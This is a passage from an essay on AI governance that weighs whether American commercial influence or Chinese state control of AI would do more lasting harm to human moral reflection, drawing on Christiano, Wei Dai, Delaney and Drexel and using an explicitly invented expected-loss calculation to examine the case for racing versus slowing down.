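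Persuasion is the hardest part to separate because it is part of both activities. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments, since he knows things she doesn't and they have to settle their disagreements. But Bob has a motive to mislead her, leave out inconvenient facts and play on her fears. If they suspect each other of this, both have a reason to become smarter faster, or to hand decisions to an AI system before they have good grounds to trust it.

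Christiano suggests that people could deliberate apart for a long time, or agree early on rules against manipulation. He expects both to be messy. People who separate can't learn from each other, and some may have turned hostile by the time they meet again. Rules would meet resistance from the people they hurt. A limit on political advertising, for example, would hurt whoever has the most money to spend on it.

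### Does competition also correct mistakes?

Christiano admits that, under competition, a community that reasons badly tends to lose influence to people with more accurate views. If AI protected everyone's wealth however badly they reasoned, such a community could spend a fortune on projects that nobody would like. He would therefore keep some kinds of competition, such as countries trying to be good places to live.

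Wei Dai, whom Forethought describes as a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, suspects that few people know how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He argues that the European Enlightenment's standards of reasoning spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty or status. He adds that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can also disrupt standards by accident.

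Dai thinks humanity will probably lose more than half of the future's potential value because people deliberate badly, while Christiano guesses about 20 per cent. Christiano attributes half of that loss to mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid, and half to harder ones. Competition might prevent about half of the easier mistakes but few of the harder ones, so on his numbers it would save roughly 5 per cent of the future's potential value.

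Neither estimate comes from data. They differ mainly because Christiano expects most people to recover from bad ideas eventually, and Dai doesn't see why they would. Christiano says he sees little evidence that societies often get permanently worse at reasoning. Dai accepts that direct evidence is hard to get, since nobody can see the far future, but answers that the current decline is already severe. For example, people close to him became certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. Such cases show that people can get stuck on a bad idea for a while, but not that they never recover.

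Christiano thinks much of the avoidable loss would come from people locking in a poor view before they had finished thinking, and he estimates that totalitarian governments account for only a small minority of that risk. He says it isn't clear whether a totalitarian society would be better or worse at avoiding this than a global democracy. A majority can also bind itself too early, as can parents who lock in their children's values. He would restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make possible, whoever wanted to make them.

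Christiano's argument is a reason not to assume that free societies are safe from lock-in, but we can infer little from it about America and China as they are now, because he was comparing two idealized societies on one risk. He wasn't claiming that people can think as freely under the CCP as in a democracy.

His distinction also doesn't separate good influences from bad ones. Shapiro (2017), in *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy*, argues that democracy depends on competition between political programmes, and that formal deliberation undermines this competition. People with intense preferences and abundant resources can take over a deliberative forum and bargain for what they want. If Shapiro is right, rival parties that attack each other's plans may help citizens think better than a moderated assembly would. Americans have that kind of competition and Chinese citizens don't. But Shapiro's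 warning about resources also applies to America, where AI companies will have plenty of money to influence the debate about AI.

### Delaney's case for American leadership

Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance, defends American leadership in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* (October 2025). He isn't American, but he has more friends in the US than in China, and he wonders at the start whether his preference is merely personal. He judges a future mostly by the welfare of those living in it. He says that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will think a Chinese-led future considerably worse than he does.

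Delaney expects people to live fairly comfortably under Chinese leadership. Very capable AI might make central planning good enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. Repression might also ease, because governments police speech out of fear of losing power, and a government that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear. If tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, for instance, the state might tolerate more criticism. He is far from confident about this. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and freedom of speech is worth less when speech can't change anything.

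Delaney's main objection is that such a future would miss better values, and he thinks the difference between a fairly good future and an excellent one could be astronomical. Over recent centuries, people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and he thinks most of these moral innovations began in the West. If the best values would look strange to us today, a society that lets people argue for strange views is more likely to find them. He blames the CCP's system of government rather than Chinese culture, because Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

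This argument bears directly on the comparison because it is about reflection itself, but the evidence for it is thin. Delaney says he has no particular expertise on China, and that his view of Chinese moral philosophy rests partly on how seldom he hears about it. He is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his values, but quite uncertain how much better.

The argument also assumes that people in a free society will keep producing and debating strange ideas. Delaney doesn't consider commercial influence. A country could keep every legal freedom he values and still produce little moral innovation if most of its citizens took their moral questions to chatbots that agreed with them.

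### Would American pluralism survive?

Several people who replied to Delaney doubted that America would remain as he described it. Kevin Xia asked whether it would still be a liberal democracy after developing AGI, given recent concerns about democratic backsliding. Delaney agreed that the risk is very real, but answered that a risk of backsliding is better than an existing autocracy.

Joseph Chu worries that Western capitalism could turn into "techno-feudalism", in which the leaders of AI companies own everything and everyone else lives on an income that those owners could withdraw. He thinks the CCP is more likely to share the wealth because it is at least nominally communist, though he concedes that the party might keep it instead. People who depended on a company's goodwill would be free to reflect but might have no power to act on their conclusions. Delaney replied that a state may also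 neglect people who are no longer economically useful unless they keep political power, and that keeping it requires democracy.

Dai gave a different reason to doubt that markets would keep values diverse. Today's economy needs many separate people and firms to make decisions, because no central planner knows enough. He expects that after AGI, each decision-maker will be a copy of one central system or share its values, because this avoids the waste that conflicting incentives cause. The economy would then lose its variety without any government demanding it.

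Dai also fears too much variety. Western subcultures might use AI to become self-sufficient, perhaps in space, and live by rules that no outsider could challenge. Some of the moral views Delaney would most dislike, such as the belief that certain thoughts deserve eternal punishment, are more prominent in the West. Dai is torn and "may actually slightly prefer" a Chinese-led future, despite his family's history with the CCP. He considers both futures incredibly risky if the transition comes soon.

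A survey reported by David Althaus provides some evidence against Dai's example. About 16 to 19 per cent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10 to 14 per cent of Americans. Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully, and Althaus had already warned that online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable. The figures don't establish which country has more dangerous moral views, but they do show that people should infer little from a country's religious reputation.

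Elias Au-Yeung suggested that an American-led future has a wider range of possible outcomes, including worse ones. A pluralistic society may discover better values than a controlled one, but it may also let a company or movement do something that a cautious central government would have stopped. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes could accept much of Delaney's argument and still hesitate over his conclusion.

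### Do a country's values follow its technology?

Even if America stays liberal, its AI products may not spread liberal values. Drexel criticizes the assumption that whichever country builds the best AI will spread its values. Britain's institutions did spread during its industrial lead, but technological leads can be short. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and Chinese AI labs tend to trail American ones by months. The internet is a more direct precedent. American engineers designed it to resist central control, yet China turned it into a system of surveillance and censorship with help from American companies.

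Drexel writes that American AI "may actually erode American values", citing deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that amplify extreme content. The experiments on feeds found small effects on political attitudes, and sometimes none, which supports a more limited claim. But his wider point doesn't depend on the size of those effects. A lead gives American companies more customers, and the effect on those customers depends on how the companies design their products.

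The technology critic Tristan Harris made the same point about the earlier race to build social media. "We beat China to social media," he told GZERO Media (2025), and argued that this had made America "radically weaker". He thinks countries should compete over how well they apply and govern a technology.

Drexel also warns that cheap Chinese models, trained to comply with the CCP's rules, could outsell slightly better American ones in much of the world. Someone in a developing country might then get the CCP's account of history from one product and an engagement-driven feed from another, whichever country had the most advanced AI.

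Drexel recommends a presidential council or congressional commission to develop a clearer vision of democratic AI. Such a body could improve public debate, but its vision would protect reflection only if people were free to reject it. If the US government chose a moral vision and pressed companies to build it into their models, it would be doing a milder version of what Drexel condemns the Chinese government for doing.

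### Comparing the two influences

American commercial influence probably reaches more people than Chinese censorship does. American companies sell to people in most countries, including many who would never accept American political control. Chinese censorship covers everyone who uses a lawful chatbot in mainland China, but its influence abroad comes mainly through the models and surveillance systems China exports. If China led in AI, it could extend that influence, though foreign governments would have reasons to resist.

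The state probably influences people more deeply than companies do, at least on political subjects. New textbooks changed students' trust in officials, and students who read uncensored news for a few months came to trust the government less. The feed experiments mostly found smaller changes. This comparison is rough, because students spend years with their textbooks, while most experiments on feeds and chatbots last weeks. Companies may have the deeper influence on private life. A government that controls what people say about the Party may care little how they spend their evenings, whereas a companion app may influence whom they confide in and what they expect from love.

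The two countries differ most clearly in how much dissent they allow. Americans can campaign against a product or run for office to regulate it. Chinese users could complain publicly about losing their AI companions, but they couldn't campaign to end one-party rule. If Anthropic is right that AI could replace the human enforcers of repression, this gap may widen. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it would benefit from policies against its Chinese rivals, but the mechanism it describes is plausible.

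The last difference is *reversibility*. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI* expects regular elections to give Americans a couple of chances to change direction radically before anyone locks in the long-term future, while China might get none. The forum user titotal objected to Delaney that Chinese leaders have also changed their worldview several times in the past century. But Chinese citizens couldn't vote for those changes, and Delaney answered that future leaders could use AI to prevent further ones.

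A dictatorship can also change because its ideas fail in practice. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano suggests that communist China may have abandoned bad ideas only because they failed to solve basic material problems, though he sees little evidence for this. If it is true, abundance could make a regime harder to reform, because AI would feed people however mistaken the official ideas were. A rich market society might lose the same pressure to correct its mistakes, since people whose AI systems met all their needs could live by poor values without suffering much for it.

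### How the ranking depends on the numbers

Overall, state control looks worse for reflection, but that judgement combines several uncertain ones. A calculation with invented numbers can show which of them matter most. Let reach be the share of humanity affected, and depth be how far the influence moves people from values they would endorse, where 1 is completely. Multiplying these by the chance of permanence gives an expected permanent loss:

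| Influence | Reach | Depth | Chance of permanence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, under an American lead | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| The state, under a Chinese lead | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

On these numbers, state control is a little over three times as bad. The order reverses if the state's chance of permanence falls below 0.15, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.15 equals the commercial score of 0.054. Someone might put the chance that low if they expect the CCP to change or lose power despite having advanced AI. Changing only the commercial side affects the order less, since its depth would have to rise from 0.2 to about 0.67, or its permanence from 0.3 to certainty, just to match the state.

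The permanence estimate of 0.3 for commerce may also be too high. The chain of five claims about commercial lock-in had about an 8 per cent chance of holding when each claim was given a 60 per cent chance. With a permanence of 0.08, the expected loss from commerce would be about 0.014.

Suppose that racing raises the chance of American leadership by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is 0.1 × (0.18 − 0.054), or about 0.013. If a catastrophe that killed everyone counts as a loss of 1, racing stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk of such a catastrophe by roughly 1.3 percentage points. Someone could therefore be confident that American leadership is better for reflection and still oppose racing because of a fairly small increase in that risk.

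The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the original assumptions | Gain from racing | Added catastrophe risk that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.013 | 1.3 points |
| Racing raises the chance of American leadership by only 2 points | 0.003 | 0.3 points |
| Under an American lead, Chinese state control continues with a reach of 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.7 points |
| The same, but a Chinese lead also brings commercial influence as strong as America's | 0.012 | 1.2 points |
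| An American lead has a 20 per cent chance of producing state control as bad as China's | 0.009 | 0.9 points |
| The state's chance of permanence is 0.1 | Slightly below zero | Racing loses without any added risk |

An American lead could expose people to both commercial influence and state censorship, because it wouldn't necessarily end censorship inside China. Allowing for this halves the gain from racing. But China has its own feeds and companion apps, so a Chinese lead could also bring both influences, and including that possibility restores most of the gain. Counting both influences for only one country's lead would bias the comparison.

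The calculation counts only permanent losses, so it gives no weight to a critic's 20 years in prison unless the regime lasts forever. It treats a slight influence on everyone as equal to a severe influence on a few people, although many people would think the severe influence is worse. It also treats reach, depth and permanence as independent, but a government that controls people deeply may find it easier to make that control permanent, and a company whose influence becomes obvious may provoke people to reverse it.

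It also treats leadership as a prize that one country wins. Another contributor to the same discussion of Chinese and American AGI says people rarely face a choice between only America and only China having it. The more realistic choice is whether Chinese AGI arrives 6 to 12 months after American AGI or 3 to 6 months after. Anthropic similarly says the word "race" falsely suggests a finish line. The value of a few extra months depends on what America does with them.

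### What this means for slowing down

The comparison gives some support to people who want America to stay ahead, but it doesn't justify every attempt to go faster. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organization that studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of an arms race with China has helped people resist calls for slower development and stronger regulation. People who talk this way often go from "an American lead would be better" to "any delay would be worse" without arguing for that step. Arepo, a reader of Delaney's essay, argued that Chinese government may be worse for people's welfare than most liberal democracies, but that the harm from raising global tensions to prevent a Chinese victory may still be much greater than the benefit.

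How much a delay would lower the chance of American leadership depends on why China is close behind. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* suggests that Chinese labs stay near the frontier partly by training on the output of American models. If so, faster American progress also speeds up China, and racing might add only a percentage point or two to the chance of American leadership. The post acknowledges that this could change if China overcame its shortage of advanced chips.

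Racing might also reduce the risk of catastrophe in some circumstances, which the calculation doesn't allow for. Delaney thinks a Chinese lead would probably be narrow and push both countries to take reckless risks. A country that is a year ahead can pause for three months more easily than one that is a month ahead. This supports building a lead only if the country then uses part of it for safety, and Delaney isn't sure that America would slow down when it mattered.

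Slowing down could also make commercial influence less dangerous, but only if someone used the time well. Suppose the chance of American leadership is 80 per cent with racing and 70 per cent without it. With the original numbers, the expected loss is 0.079 with racing and 0.092 without, so racing is better if we leave out the risk of catastrophe. But if legislators used the delay to halve the chance that commercial influence becomes permanent, the expected loss without racing would fall to 0.073. Slowing down would then be slightly better even if racing added no risk of catastrophe. If the delay produced no new rules, America would have given up some of its lead without changing its companies' business models.

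*Wei Dai's Shortform* argues that defending people against AI persuasion may require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, which could take several decades. Christiano's approach might need less delay, because people could keep deliberating while trustworthy AI systems competed on their behalf. But nobody has yet built systems that can do this reliably, and Christiano admits that he has no clean solution for persuasion.

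If America alone paused for decades, China would have time to catch up, so Dai's argument supports an agreement between the two countries much better than it supports unilateral restraint. Drexel notes that an American-Soviet agreement on nuclear weapons also seemed fanciful early in the Cold War. Christiano's account of Alice and Bob suggests a reason to negotiate early. While neither knows who will end up stronger, each has an interest in promising to treat the loser well, but the stronger one loses that interest once the winner is obvious.
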